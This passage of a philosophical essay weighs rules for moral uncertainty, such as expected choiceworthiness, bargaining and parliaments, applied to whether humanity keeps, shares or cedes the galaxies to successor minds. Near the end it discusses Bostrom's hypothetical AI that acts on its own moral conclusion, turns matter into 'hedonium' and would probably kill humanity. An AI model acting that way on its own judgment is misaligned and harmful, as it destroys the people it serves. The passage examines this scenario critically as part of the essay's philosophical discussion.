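The species-neutral view could have infinite stakes too, for example if the successors' civilisation could last for ever. Beckstead and Thomas think that infinite payoffs are consistent with present cosmology. If both views have infinite stakes, Replace is worth (1 − p) × ∞ and Keep is worth p × ∞. Both are infinite at every p between 0 and 1, so the formula can't rank them, even for someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of one view.

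Beckstead and Thomas reject the idea that all prospects with some chance of an infinite payoff are equally good. One could therefore break the tie by choosing the option more likely to bring an infinite payoff. One would then choose Keep if p is above one half and Replace if it is below. This rule gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory, but it assumes that the two infinite payoffs are equally good, which neither view can establish.

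Share may avoid the problem. If humanity's survival in 20 galaxies is infinitely good on the human-centred view, and an endless civilisation in all the other galaxies is infinitely good on the species-neutral view, then Share leads to an infinitely good outcome whichever view is right. But someone could reply that successors would also have lived for ever in those 20 galaxies, so Share involves an infinite loss on the species-neutral view. The decision-maker would then have to compare one infinity with another again.

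### Insects and large populations

Finite stakes can produce results nearly as strange. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is sympathetic to the view that species doesn't matter morally, but is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. She then reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, which is more than a billion for every human. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a ratio roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger, but the example works with either.) Her credence that insects are sentient is very small, but not small enough to offset their number. She therefore devotes almost all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering, even though she is almost sure that this work is worthless.

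Heiyau's doubt is about a fact, so a special rule for moral doubt wouldn't help her. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think her behaviour is arguably inappropriate, but they aren't sure that fanaticism is always objectionable, or that anyone can reasonably avoid it. They also give a case where it seems right to let a small credence decide. Someone who is almost certain that only consequences matter might still be right to refuse to kill one person for a slightly better result, because she has some credence that killing is gravely wrong.

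Greaves and Ord show that MEC can give one moral view this kind of influence over a whole class of decisions. They compare theories about which populations are better. On the Total View, a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, and on the Average View, it is the average. On person-affecting views, the only people who count are those who already exist, or those who will exist whatever one chooses. Greaves and Ord find that as the populations get larger, MEC comes to rank the options as the Total View does, even for someone with very little credence in that view.

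Their simplest case is adding one person. Suppose N people have an average well-being of 50, and the new person would have a well-being of 10. Adding her is better by 10 on the Total View, whatever N is. On the Average View it is worse by 40/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has 1 per cent credence in the Total View and 99 per cent in the Average View, and treats one point of average well-being as worth 1,000 points of total well-being. Weighted by credence, the gain on the Total View is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and the loss on the Average View is 0.99 × 1,000 × 40/(N + 1). Once N is above about 396,000, the gain is larger and MEC favours adding her. A different exchange rate would change this threshold but not eliminate it.

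In their other two cases, the stakes on the Total View keep growing while those on the other views stay within a limit. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being. On the Total View, the expected gain is 700 million lives and the loss is equivalent to 7 million. On a person-affecting view, there is only the loss. If a living person's well-being has the same value on both views, the net gain on the Total View is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. The sacrifice is therefore worth making for anyone whose credence in the Total View is more than about a hundredth of her credence in the person-affecting view. When Greaves and Ord do the same calculation for settling 100,000 planets,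 the ratio is a hundred million to one.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The views are only about which outcomes are better. They say nothing about rights or duties.
- Each view supplies numerical differences in value, ranks every pair of outcomes, and never ranks them in a circle. An outcome's value also doesn't depend on which outcome turns out to be actual.
- Differences in value on one view can be compared with those on another, and the exchange rate doesn't change as the population grows.
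- The person has some credence in the Total View. On the rival views, the case against the option that the Total View favours shrinks or stays within a limit as the population grows.
- The additional lives are good enough. On "critical-level" views, adding a life is an improvement only if its well-being is above some fixed level.

The last assumption matters because critical-level views have unlimited stakes too. The Total View is the critical-level view with a level of zero, and in large populations MEC follows a weighted average of the critical-level views the person finds credible. For example, a credence of 40 per cent in the Total View and 10 per cent in a view with a critical level of 50 has the same effect as a credence of 50 per cent in a critical level of 10. She should then oppose adding lives with a well-being of 8, however many there are. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About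 the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, also notes that the Total View isn't the only unbounded view, and discusses asymmetric views, on which avoiding bad lives usually matters more than creating good ones.

In a large enough universe, the species-neutral view can outweigh the ceiling view, because the stakes on the ceiling view stop growing. It doesn't necessarily outweigh the linear human-centred view, which Greaves and Ord's list of rivals leaves out, because the stakes on the two views grow equally fast. If human welfare is worth the same on both, k stays at the earlier figure of 99 whether people are dividing 20 galaxies or 20 billion, so someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of the linear view should choose Keep in both cases.

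### Accepting the verdict

One response to fanaticism is to accept what MEC recommends. Greaves and Ord distinguish cases that resemble insurance from those that resemble "Pascal's Mugging", an example adapted from Bostrom. In that example, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. However little you believe him, you can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Handing it over seems absurd, but people sensibly insure their homes even though their chance of ever claiming is well under 1 per cent.

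Greaves and Ord think a person's credence in the Total View should probably be at least 1 per cent, because it is a natural theory that a sizeable minority of specialists accept. Her credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good should be well under 0.0001 per cent. On this test, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the species-neutral view is right is closer to the risks people insure against than to Pascal's mugging. So a person who is 99.9 per cent sure of the human-centred view can't ignore the species-neutral view just because she thinks it unlikely.

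She has better grounds for questioning k. If k is 5 × 10¹², giving successors 20 more galaxies is worth 5,000 times everything at stake on the human-centred view. The argument for such a high ratio depends on the first two galaxies of humans having equal value on both views, and someone who values humanity for its own sake has good reason to doubt that they do.

Even so, accepting MEC without any limit has an unpleasant consequence. For any population of very happy people, however large, MEC ranks some much larger population higher, although no life in it is more than barely above the person's average critical level. This holds even if her credence in the Total View is one in a trillion. Greaves and Ord concede that this result is much more like the mugging, but they think it supports changing MEC only for the most extreme cases.

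### Limiting the stakes

A person could instead limit k, so that no view can have more than, say, a million times as much at stake as its rival. Someone with 99.9 per cent credence in the human-centred view should then choose Share. But if Share isn't available, a limit of a million is too high to help, because Replace beats Keep whenever k is above 999.

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to explain the drawback of putting a limit on value. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working,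 and the person dies that night.

There are three ways to respond to the devil. A reckless person gives up any sure thing, however good, for even a tiny chance of something vastly better. A timid person refuses one of the trades to avoid a tiny increase in risk, however much the devil offers. The third way is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Recklessness is very nearly what other philosophers call fanaticism, so anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism and keep that principle has to be timid.

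Timidity can look just as unreasonable. Suppose ten billion more years of happy life would take someone almost to the limit of how good extra life can be. She will get those years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that she might refuse to have the ten billion years increased to 10⁸⁰ if the misery would last one second longer. A limit on value can also favour strange bets. In a society whose history has almost certainly been wonderful, total value may already be close to the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An action that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible could then be better than one that helps everyone, because if the past was terrible, those few people's welfare would make a real difference to the total.

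A limit on k has the same drawback. Once the stakes reach the limit, the person would refuse an extra one-in-a-trillion risk of losing humanity's 20 galaxies, even if accepting it would let the successors do a trillion times as much good.

The reckless alternative has serious problems too. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of an enormous finite payoff to any sure thing should prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff even more, so she can't easily avoid infinity obsession. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, given one very plausible principle, a reckless person must think some gambles are better than any of their possible outcomes. They regard the problem as an unsolved paradox, which seems fair.

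### Ignoring tiny credences

Ignoring any view with less credence than some threshold, such as 1 per cent, makes the result depend on how people divide views, as my favourite theory does. Under a 1 per cent threshold, someone with 99.9 per cent credence in the human-centred view should choose Keep. A person with 2 per cent credence in the species-neutral view would have to take it seriously, but she could ignore it if she divided it into four versions and gave each one half a per cent.

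Beckstead and Thomas describe the same problem for unlikely outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" can be counted as one likely outcome or as a great many slightly different ones, each very unlikely. Their improved rule disregards only the outcomes at the best and worst ends of the range, except to break ties. The result no longer depends on how outcomes are divided, but the rule still gives odd results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just over it.

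### Giving both views the same stakes

Equalising the ranges of the two views sets k to 1, so neither view can win by having more at stake. A person with 99.9 per cent credence in the human-centred view should then choose Keep. Greaves and Ord agree that methods of this kind, including variance normalisation, make it much harder for one view to overwhelm another, though some of them still allow it.

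Equalising the ranges also stops MEC from giving more weight to views with higher stakes, which is what made it attractive. When Replace and Keep are the only options, the method gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the view one thinks most likely. The method also fails for a view with infinite stakes, because an infinite gap multiplied by any positive number, however small, is still infinite.

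### Abandoning MEC

Perhaps the trouble is with taking averages at all. Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that supports this diagnosis and doesn't require anyone to compare stakes across views. Suppose that a person's preferences obey expected utility theory, and that every view she finds credible ranks options in the same way. Suppose also that she prefers A to B whenever A is at least as good on all those views and better on at least one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her own scale of value is a weighted sum of the scales on the different views:

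u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight α is greater than zero, so if value has no upper limit on one of the views, it has none in the sum either, however small that view's weight. She must therefore be reckless if she has any credence in a reckless view. To avoid this, she has to give up one of the assumptions. Beckstead and Thomas think it reasonable to take their argument as an objection to using expected utility theory to handle moral doubt.

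What she should use instead is less clear. The "my favourite theory" rule prevents a tiny credence from deciding, but it can lead her to plans that are worse on every view she believes possible. A rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Beckstead and Thomas show that the best-known rule of this kind is still reckless if value has no limit.

Such a rule can also favour ending humanity. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares a charity that tries to secure a long, happy future with one that works for a painless end to the species. The first makes such a future more likely but also slightly raises the chance of a long, miserable one, so someone who is risk-averse enough should support the second. Bargaining between the views is another alternative to MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it somewhat more resistant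 to fanaticism, but not immune.

### When neither credence is tiny

Most people who feel torn between the human-centred and species-neutral views don't have 99.9 per cent credence in either. Here is what each response recommends if k is 5 × 10¹²:

| Response | Best option at p = 0.999 | Best option at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the verdict of MEC | Replace | Replace |
| Limit k to one million | Share | Share |
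| Ignore credences below 1 per cent | Keep | Replace |
| Make the range equal on both views | Keep | Share |
| Follow my favourite theory | Keep | Keep |

Ignoring tiny credences doesn't help the person at 60 per cent, because she has 40 per cent credence in the species-neutral view. Neither does changing MEC only for extreme cases, as Greaves and Ord suggest. If she chooses Replace, she is acting on a view that she thinks has a good chance of being right, so she isn't being fanatical. The only doubtful part of the calculation is the figure for k.

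Limiting k or equalising the ranges would change her choice, but only by replacing that figure with another, and both have the drawbacks already described. She would do better to ask whether she believes the comparison that produced the original figure. At 60 per cent credence, Share is best for any k between about 0.14 and 1.4 billion. If she thinks a fully settled human future has the same value on both views, k is only 999 even if successors use resources a thousand times as well as humans do, so she should choose Share without any special rule against large stakes.

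She should also look for small credences within her 60 per cent. If 1 per cent of her total credence is in a view on which humanity's survival has infinite value, MEC rules out Replace, whatever she thinks about k. The threshold in the table wouldn't exclude that view, since 1 per cent is not below it. She would have to decide whether she thinks survival matters infinitely more than anything that could happen to the successors, or only that it should come before other human concerns.

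## Bargaining and voting between the views

Someone who can't settle on a stakes ratio could imagine the two views negotiating instead. Newberry and Ord trace this idea to Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Bostrom described it in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*. Each moral view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in that view. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person acts on the result. Bostrom admitted that the model was "a bit under-determined", since he hadn't given rules for the bargaining or the voting. A later LessWrong post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, asked readers to work out the details together.

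Bargaining helps most when the delegates care about different things. A utilitarian delegation might want artificial minds to replace humans. A Kantian delegation, which thinks nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means, would refuse to allow any killing but might care little how happy people were. They could agree to leave humans alive and make their lives as happy as possible. This deal might not work in the running case, since Replace involves no killing and the Kantians might have nothing to object to. Delegates for the human-centred view would still object, but they want the same galaxies as the species-neutral delegates, so a deal is harder to find.

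### Proportional chances voting

Under ordinary majority voting, 60 delegates for the human-centred view could vote for Keep and ignore the other 40. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord propose proportional chances voting:

1. Each view gets, say, one delegate for each percentage point of credence.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can propose new options, promise to vote together for a compromise, or trade a vote on one question for a vote on another.
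3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance of winning is its share of the vote.

Suppose there are 60 human-centred delegates and 40 species-neutral ones, and each votes for their favourite option. Keep has a 60 per cent chance of winning and Replace has 40 per cent, so the expected score is 0.6 on the human-centred view and 0.4 on the species-neutral view. If everyone votes for Share instead, the scores are 0.91 and almost 1. Both sides do better, so both have a reason to agree to it. Under majority voting the 60 would have no such reason, because they could guarantee Keep, which scores 1 on their view.

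Even a very large majority can gain from a deal. If 95 delegates are human-centred and 5 are species-neutral, the expected scores without a deal are 0.95 for the human-centred view and 0.05 for the species-neutral view. Suppose the five species-neutral delegates switch from Replace to Share, and in return one human-centred delegate switches from Keep to Share. Keep then has a 94 per cent chance and Share has 6 per cent, which raises the expected scores to about 0.99 and 0.06.

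A lottery can still pick an option that hardly anyone voted for. Newberry and Ord avoid this by letting the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they never notice. With 60 delegates against 40, the parliament then chooses Share. With 95 against 5, it chooses Keep by 94 votes to 6. If Share isn't available, there is no compromise to vote for, and the parliament chooses whichever of Replace and Keep belongs to the more likely view, as my favourite theory does.

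Newberry and Ord think some kinds of parliament are better than MEC at finding compromises. Suppose each view scores its own favourite option 1 and the other's favourite 0, and both score a third option 0.4. MEC never selects the third option, whatever p and k are, because one of the two favourites always has a higher average. A parliament might select it, since neither side would find it a disaster. But proportional chances voting wouldn't select it if the delegates care only about their expected scores. With equal numbers, each side expects 0.5 from the lottery and would turn down 0.4. They would accept the third option only if they disliked gambling more than the views they represent do.

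### The Nash bargaining solution

With 60 delegates against 40, many deals would leave both sides better off. All 100 delegates could vote for Share, or ten of the human-centred delegates could still vote for Keep while the other 90 vote for Share. To choose between them, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard method from economics, the Nash bargaining solution, in a version that allows for unequal credences.

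It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each view is assumed to get if the delegates reach no bargain. Let d₁ be the human-centred score at that point and d₂ the species-neutral score. The method considers every option, and every lottery between options, that leaves neither view worse off than at the disagreement point. It selects the one with the largest value of

N(A) = (h(A) − d₁)ᵖ × (n(A) − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ.

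Each bracket is a view's gain from the bargain, and the exponents give more influence to the view with more credence.

This method needs no common scale. If we multiply all the species-neutral scores by 1,000, the second bracket becomes 1,000 times as large for every option, so all the products increase by the same factor and their order stays the same. Adding a constant to all of a view's scores also changes nothing, because the score at the disagreement point rises by the same amount. As with MEC, splitting a view into identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

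Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which two views score three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with the disagreement point at (0, 0). At even credence, the middle option has a product of 0.7, while a coin flip between the other two has a product of 0.5. The middle option has the highest product whenever the credence in each view is between 0.3 and 0.7. MEC selects it over the same range if both views have equal stakes.

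In the running case, with the disagreement point at (0, 0), Replace and Keep both have a product of zero because each gives one view no gain. At even credence, Share has a product of about 0.95. Share is the solution whenever p is between about one in a billion and 10/11 (about 0.91). MEC with k at 1 gave almost the same range, with an upper limit of 0.92.

When p is above 10/11, the solution is a lottery between Share and Keep in which Keep's chance is 11p − 10. For example, if p is 0.95, Keep has a 45 per cent chance. Humanity survives under both Share and Keep. When p is below one in a billion, the solution is a lottery between Replace and Share.

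### Choosing the disagreement point

When two companies fail to agree on a contract, there is usually a fact about what happens next. There is no such fact about two moral views in one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several disagreement points:

- Each view could get its lowest score among the available options. In the running case, this is (0, 0). They prefer to leave out dominated options, so that one like the rat experiment in their grant example can't affect the result.
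- A lottery could pick one view to decide everything, with each view's chance equal to the person's credence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the random dictator point. In the running case, it is (p, 1 − p).
- Each view could get what would happen if the person did nothing, or if she did whatever was best apart from morality.

The choice of disagreement point can greatly change what the person should do. Suppose she has 90 per cent credence in the human-centred view. She should choose Share if the disagreement point is (0, 0), but a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of Keep and a 20 per cent chance of Share if it is the random dictator point. In the second case, the human-centred delegates already expect 0.9 without a deal. Share would give them only about 0.009 more, so they would lose little by holding out for something better. With the random dictator point, Share is the solution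 only if p is between about 0.00003 and 0.73.

The results are even stranger if the disagreement point is what happens when nobody acts. If humans keep all the galaxies by default, the disagreement point is Keep. No deal can give the human-centred delegates more than they already have, so they refuse every change. The person should then choose Keep even if she has only 1 per cent credence in the human-centred view. If successors take everything by default, she should choose Replace even if she has 99 per cent credence in that view.

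Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the task is simply to choose a disagreement point that produces a satisfactory theory. But someone unsure whether to choose Share or Keep can't easily tell which theory is satisfactory. She now has to find a disagreement point instead of k, and it can change her choice just as much.

Greaves describes another difficulty, which arises if a person has any credence in a view that rates all outcomes equally. Nothing can be a gain on that view, so one of the brackets is always zero and every option has a product of zero. Someone with 1 per cent credence that nothing matters would therefore get no advice. It would be reasonable to ignore such a view, since its delegates would have no reason to vote, but ignoring it requires an extra rule. MEC doesn't need one, because a view that rates everything equally adds the same amount to every option's total.

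### A lottery over human extinction

If Replace and Keep are the only options, the Nash solution is a lottery. Let p be the credence in the human-centred view. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), a lottery that keeps humanity with probability q has a Nash product of qᵖ(1 − q)¹⁻ᵖ, which is largest when q equals p. Someone with 60 per cent credence in the human-centred view should therefore accept a 40 per cent chance of ending humanity. Using the random dictator point as the disagreement point leads to the same lottery.

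In a more ordinary example from Greaves, someone has 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than refraining, and 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. With the random dictator point, the Nash solution is to eat meat with 90 per cent probability. Under MEC, the better choice would probably be to refrain, since she would lose little by doing so. When there are only two options, the Nash solution does not depend on how serious the wrong might be.

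The lottery gives each view a chance in proportion to how credible it is, and it avoids my favourite theory's sudden switch from Keep to Replace. But proportional chances don't make it fair in the way a lottery between people is fair. Each person has a claim, and one who loses without having had a chance can complain. A false moral view has no claim on anyone, so if the species-neutral view is false, giving it a 40 per cent chance isn't fair to anybody.

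The lottery also lowers her chance of doing the right thing. At 90 per cent credence, following the likelier view gives her a 90 per cent chance of choosing the best option. With the lottery, her chance is only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. She could accept this if the lottery protected her better against a serious mistake, but either result is the worst possible outcome on one of the views.

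A further problem arises if she draws Replace and can still choose Keep. She then faces the same two options with the same credences, so the method requires another lottery, and she would need some other reason to stick to the first result. MEC avoids this problem because it never ranks a lottery above the best of its possible results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash approach violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory here. They don't count that as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to MEC must violate at least one of the axioms.

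Together, these points are a good reason to reject a lottery over extinction unless the two options are exactly as good as each other.

### Separate decisions and combined ones

The result of bargaining also depends on how a person groups her decisions. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reduce extinction risk or to support homeless people. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and to common-sense morality. The table lists the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

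| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions separately, she should flip a fair coin for each, because each has only two options and the views disagree about which is better. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so the average score is zero on both views. If she takes the decisions together, she should let two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both views. The utilitarian delegates concede on killing, which matters less to them than the money, and the common-sense delegates concede on the money.

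The same thing can happen with the galaxies. Share combines two decisions, giving 20 galaxies to humans and the rest to successors. Suppose someone with equal credence in the two views bargains over the 20 galaxies first and the rest afterwards. Each time, the choice is between humans and successors, so she flips a coin. Humans then have a 25 per cent chance of getting nothing. If she bargains over everything at once, she chooses Share and humanity survives. The two coin flips give an average score of 0.73 on the human-centred view and 0.5 on the species-neutral view, so Share is better on both views.

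Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious weakness. Nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. MEC avoids the problem as long as, on every view, the value of each decision's outcome doesn't depend on the other decisions. On the ceiling view, the two decisions about galaxies don't meet this condition, because 20 galaxies matter far less if humans are also getting the rest. Someone using MEC should therefore consider those two decisions together as well.

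Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament that takes narrow decisions may make a series of choices that is worse on every view than another it could have made. A parliament that decides everything at once would avoid this but would be almost impossible to use. They suggest relying on common sense, and calling the parliament when the options are fairly clear and the moral stakes aren't trivial. This seems good enough for the choice between Replace, Share and Keep, since it would hardly be sensible to decide about the 20 galaxies separately.

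### Splitting a budget or flipping a coin

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerns an apparent advantage of the Nash solution, which is that it can recommend splitting a budget between causes. Suppose James has a fixed budget for charity and is unsure whether relieving poverty or helping animals does more good, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. Under MEC, he should give everything to one cause unless the two are exactly equal. Many people in his position would rather split the money. If the disagreement point is set at each view's worst score, the Nash solution is to split the money in proportion to James's credences.

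But a lottery scores just as highly as splitting the money under this method. If James has 60 per cent credence that poverty matters more, he can give 60 per cent of the money to that cause, or hold a lottery that gives it all the money with 60 per cent probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery.

Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms rise more slowly as the gains get larger, so the method favours options that do fairly well on every view. But it works out each view's expected gain before taking the logarithm, so an even chance of everything or nothing counts the same as a guaranteed half, unless the guarantee is better according to that view.

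Suppose a person has equal credence in the species-neutral view and the linear human-centred view, and can divide the galaxies however she likes. The Nash solution is to give humans half of them, but flipping a coin between Replace and Keep is equally good. On the ceiling view, dividing the galaxies is much better than flipping a coin, because a guaranteed share is worth more than a gamble.

One defence of randomising is that if many people hold lotteries with their donations, the total will be split between the causes much as if each person had split their own donation. The two authors reply that this uses moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. This defence wouldn't help with humanity's future anyway, because there is only one future to decide about.

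Greaves doubts that splitting counts in favour of the Nash approach for two more reasons. People feel the same urge to split their money when their doubt is about facts, but the Nash approach supports splitting only when the doubt is moral. MEC can also recommend splitting if money does less good as a cause receives more of it.

### Small credences and weak bargaining positions

With the disagreement point at (0, 0) and only Replace and Keep available, a view with 1 per cent credence gets a 1 per cent chance. With other disagreement points it can get everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens. In the running case, the Nash solution is Replace, with no lottery, if

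(1 − p)/p > [h(Keep) − h(Replace)]/[h(Replace) − d₁] × [n(Replace) − d₂]/[n(Replace) − n(Keep)].

The right-hand side is small if disagreement would be far worse than Replace on the human-centred view. Suppose that without a deal humans would survive in permanent misery, which is much worse than extinction on that view and exactly as bad as Keep on the species-neutral view, so d₂ is 0. With p at 0.99, the left-hand side is about 0.0101 and the right-hand side is 1/(−d₁), so the solution is Replace if d₁ is below −99. The human-centred delegates would then accept Replace despite having 99 per cent of the seats, because a breakdown in the talks would be so much worse on their view.

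Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't sure whether real cases meet this condition, partly because nobody knows what the disagreement point should be. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, because of the grouping problem and how bargaining treats coin flips. They think the best argument against this conclusion is that bargaining is less prone to fanaticism.

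Their preference for MEC seems right if a person believes a particular value of k. If she doesn't, she could use MEC with equal ranges, which treats the running case nearly as bargaining does and never requires her to hold a lottery over extinction.

### Giving each view its own resources

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) is more optimistic about bargaining. On his approach, a person imagines herself as several sub-agents, each certain of one moral view. She gives each a share of her money and time equal to her credence in its view, and they can use their shares as they like or trade with one another.

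Sometimes the sub-agents will each spend their own share. Plant gives the example of someone with 60 per cent credence in the view that preventing threats to humanity's survival matters most, and 40 per cent in the view that helping people in poverty matters most. If neither sub-agent can offer the other a better deal, 60 per cent of the money goes to the first cause and 40 per cent to the second.

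In other cases the sub-agents have a reason to cooperate. Suppose one wants to save lives, and another thinks the world has too many people and wants to fund family planning. If each spends half the money on its own cause, the effects will largely cancel out. But both think relieving poverty is nearly as good as their first choice, so they agree to spend all the money on that.

This approach limits the influence of views with tiny credences, because their sub-agents control few resources. It also makes morality less demanding. Someone with 10 per cent credence in Singer's argument about charity would give roughly 10 per cent of her money, or a little more, since the other sub-agents might also give something.

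Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a similar idea in more detail. His imaginary agents own shares of a person's resources and can make binding contracts. In one example, two agents with 50 units each can buy X, Y or Z. For the first agent, each unit of X is worth 10, each unit of Y 9 and each unit of Z −10. For the second, the values of X and Z are swapped. If each buys its favourite, both end up with a total value of zero. If they contract to buy only Y, both end up with 900.

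Lloyd doesn't use the Nash solution to settle the terms of trade, partly because it gives less to cautious views. Suppose someone with 60 per cent credence in a view that favours global health charities uses the random dictator point. If that view is risk-averse, with value rising as the square root of its share of the money, its delegates will accept about half the money to avoid the lottery. Lloyd sees no reason why caution about risk should reduce a view's share.

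The Nash solution also requires each view to evaluate gambles by their expected value, which rules out views that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Lloyd instead has each agent rank the deals that both sides would accept and that can't be improved for one side without harming the other. He then compares the deals by the lower of the two ranks each receives, and picks the one for which that rank is highest. This method needs only rankings, so it can include views that the Nash solution excludes.

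#### Their replies on grouping and coin flips

Plant doesn't think the grouping problem counts against bargaining in principle, because planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubt, and that isn't a reason to follow simplistic rules. He gives the example of a student who must choose a career and decide where to donate. If she makes the two decisions separately, she might try to split her career between two fields and do badly in both. She can avoid this by making them together, working in one field and giving more of her money to the other.

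Lloyd deals with the problem by letting agents make contracts about future choices. Suppose two agents each receive 50 units now and 50 later. The first agent cares most about something they can buy only now, and the second about something they can buy only later. If they don't cooperate, each ends up with 750 in value. If the first decides how to spend everything now and the second decides how to spend everything later, each ends up with 1,100.

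These contracts don't bind a person to her old opinions, because Lloyd has her work out, for each new choice, what the agents would have agreed if she had always had her present credences and evidence. This removes the arbitrary grouping but requires her to consider every choice she has faced or might face later. Lloyd replies that the best versions of MEC are complicated too, and that people could use a simpler rule in practice. That is a fair defence, but the person still has much the same difficulty as a parliament that decides everything at once.

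Property rights also deal more naturally with James's budget, because each agent owns part of the money and can give it to its own cause without agreeing to a lottery. Lloyd adds that he isn't sure he shares Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's intuition that a split is better than a coin flip with the same average.

A more serious objection is that these approaches can't give a view more weight when more is at stake on it. Suppose a person moves her credence from one view to another that ranks everything the same way but makes every difference in value a hundred times as large. On Lloyd's approach, nothing changes. He accepts this because he thinks comparisons of value across moral views make no sense. Someone who accepts the earlier ratio of 99 between the species-neutral view and the linear human-centred view can't agree with him, and his method can't use that ratio.

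### When the choice can't be divided

Owning a share is less useful when the resource can't be divided. Plant discusses a person who has 40 per cent credence that eating meat is seriously wrong and is choosing between meat and salad. Having some of each would be a poor compromise, since she would still be eating meat. Plant also finds a lottery unappealing because it ignores the stakes. He would rather have the sub-agents trade over time. The person eats the salad, as the sub-agent that objects to meat prefers, and in return she does more charity work later than she otherwise would have.

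Plant also considers whether the sub-agent with more credence could overpower the other and order the meat. If this happened often, his approach would be no better than My Favourite Theory. He thinks it would be rare, because the stronger sub-agent will want the other's cooperation in future and so has a reason to behave well now.

That reply works for dinner but not for a choice between Replace and Keep. Plant compares ordinary bargaining to a repeated game, in which cooperation is worthwhile, and notes that it can be rational not to cooperate in a game played only once. The choice between Replace and Keep is about as close to such a game as any choice could be. If humanity ends, nothing is left that the human-centred sub-agent could want in return. If humans keep every galaxy, the species-neutral sub-agent can ask them to live as well as possible, but if humans use resources 1 per cent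 as well as successors do, this would achieve at most a hundredth of what successors could. Neither sub-agent has much reason to cooperate after the decision, so the stronger one has little to lose by overpowering the other.

Lloyd uses a lottery to settle choices that cannot be divided. Each agent owns tickets in proportion to the person's credence in its view, and the agent with the winning ticket decides what to do. The agents can trade tickets or make contracts before the draw. If Share is available and p is 0.6, Share is the only one of the three options that both agents prefer to the draw, so they can promise to choose it whoever wins. If only Replace and Keep are available, neither agent owns anything valuable enough to buy the other's tickets, so the draw goes ahead, with a 40 per cent chance that humanity ends.

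The outcome also depends on the size of the units. Lloyd holds a separate draw for each unit that can't be divided. If there were one draw for each of the 20 billion galaxies, humans would almost certainly get about 12 billion of them. The 40 per cent chance that humans get none and go extinct arises only if a single draw decides who gets all the galaxies.

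## Dividing the future between humans and successors

People can divide galaxies without holding a lottery, and some divisions come close to satisfying both views. Nick Bostrom proposed one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that works out what is objectively right and does it. If the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might turn everything it can reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains aren't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

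Bostrom would rather set aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still produce pleasure, so the result would be nearly as good proportionally. He concedes that someone who prefers this doesn't put morality above everything else, but thinks they can still give it great weight.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) doubts that the Milky Way's small share of the universe justifies reserving it for humans. He argues that this choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the other galaxies have no bearing on whether it is right. With the preserve, perhaps 10²⁴ beings would thrive there. Without it, perhaps 10⁴⁵ beings would be even happier for a comparable time. On those numbers, choosing the preserve would be many orders of magnitude worse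 than any other immoral act on Earth. Häggström suggests that defending the preserve as a small fraction of the universe may be as misguided as excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He still admits to sharing Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

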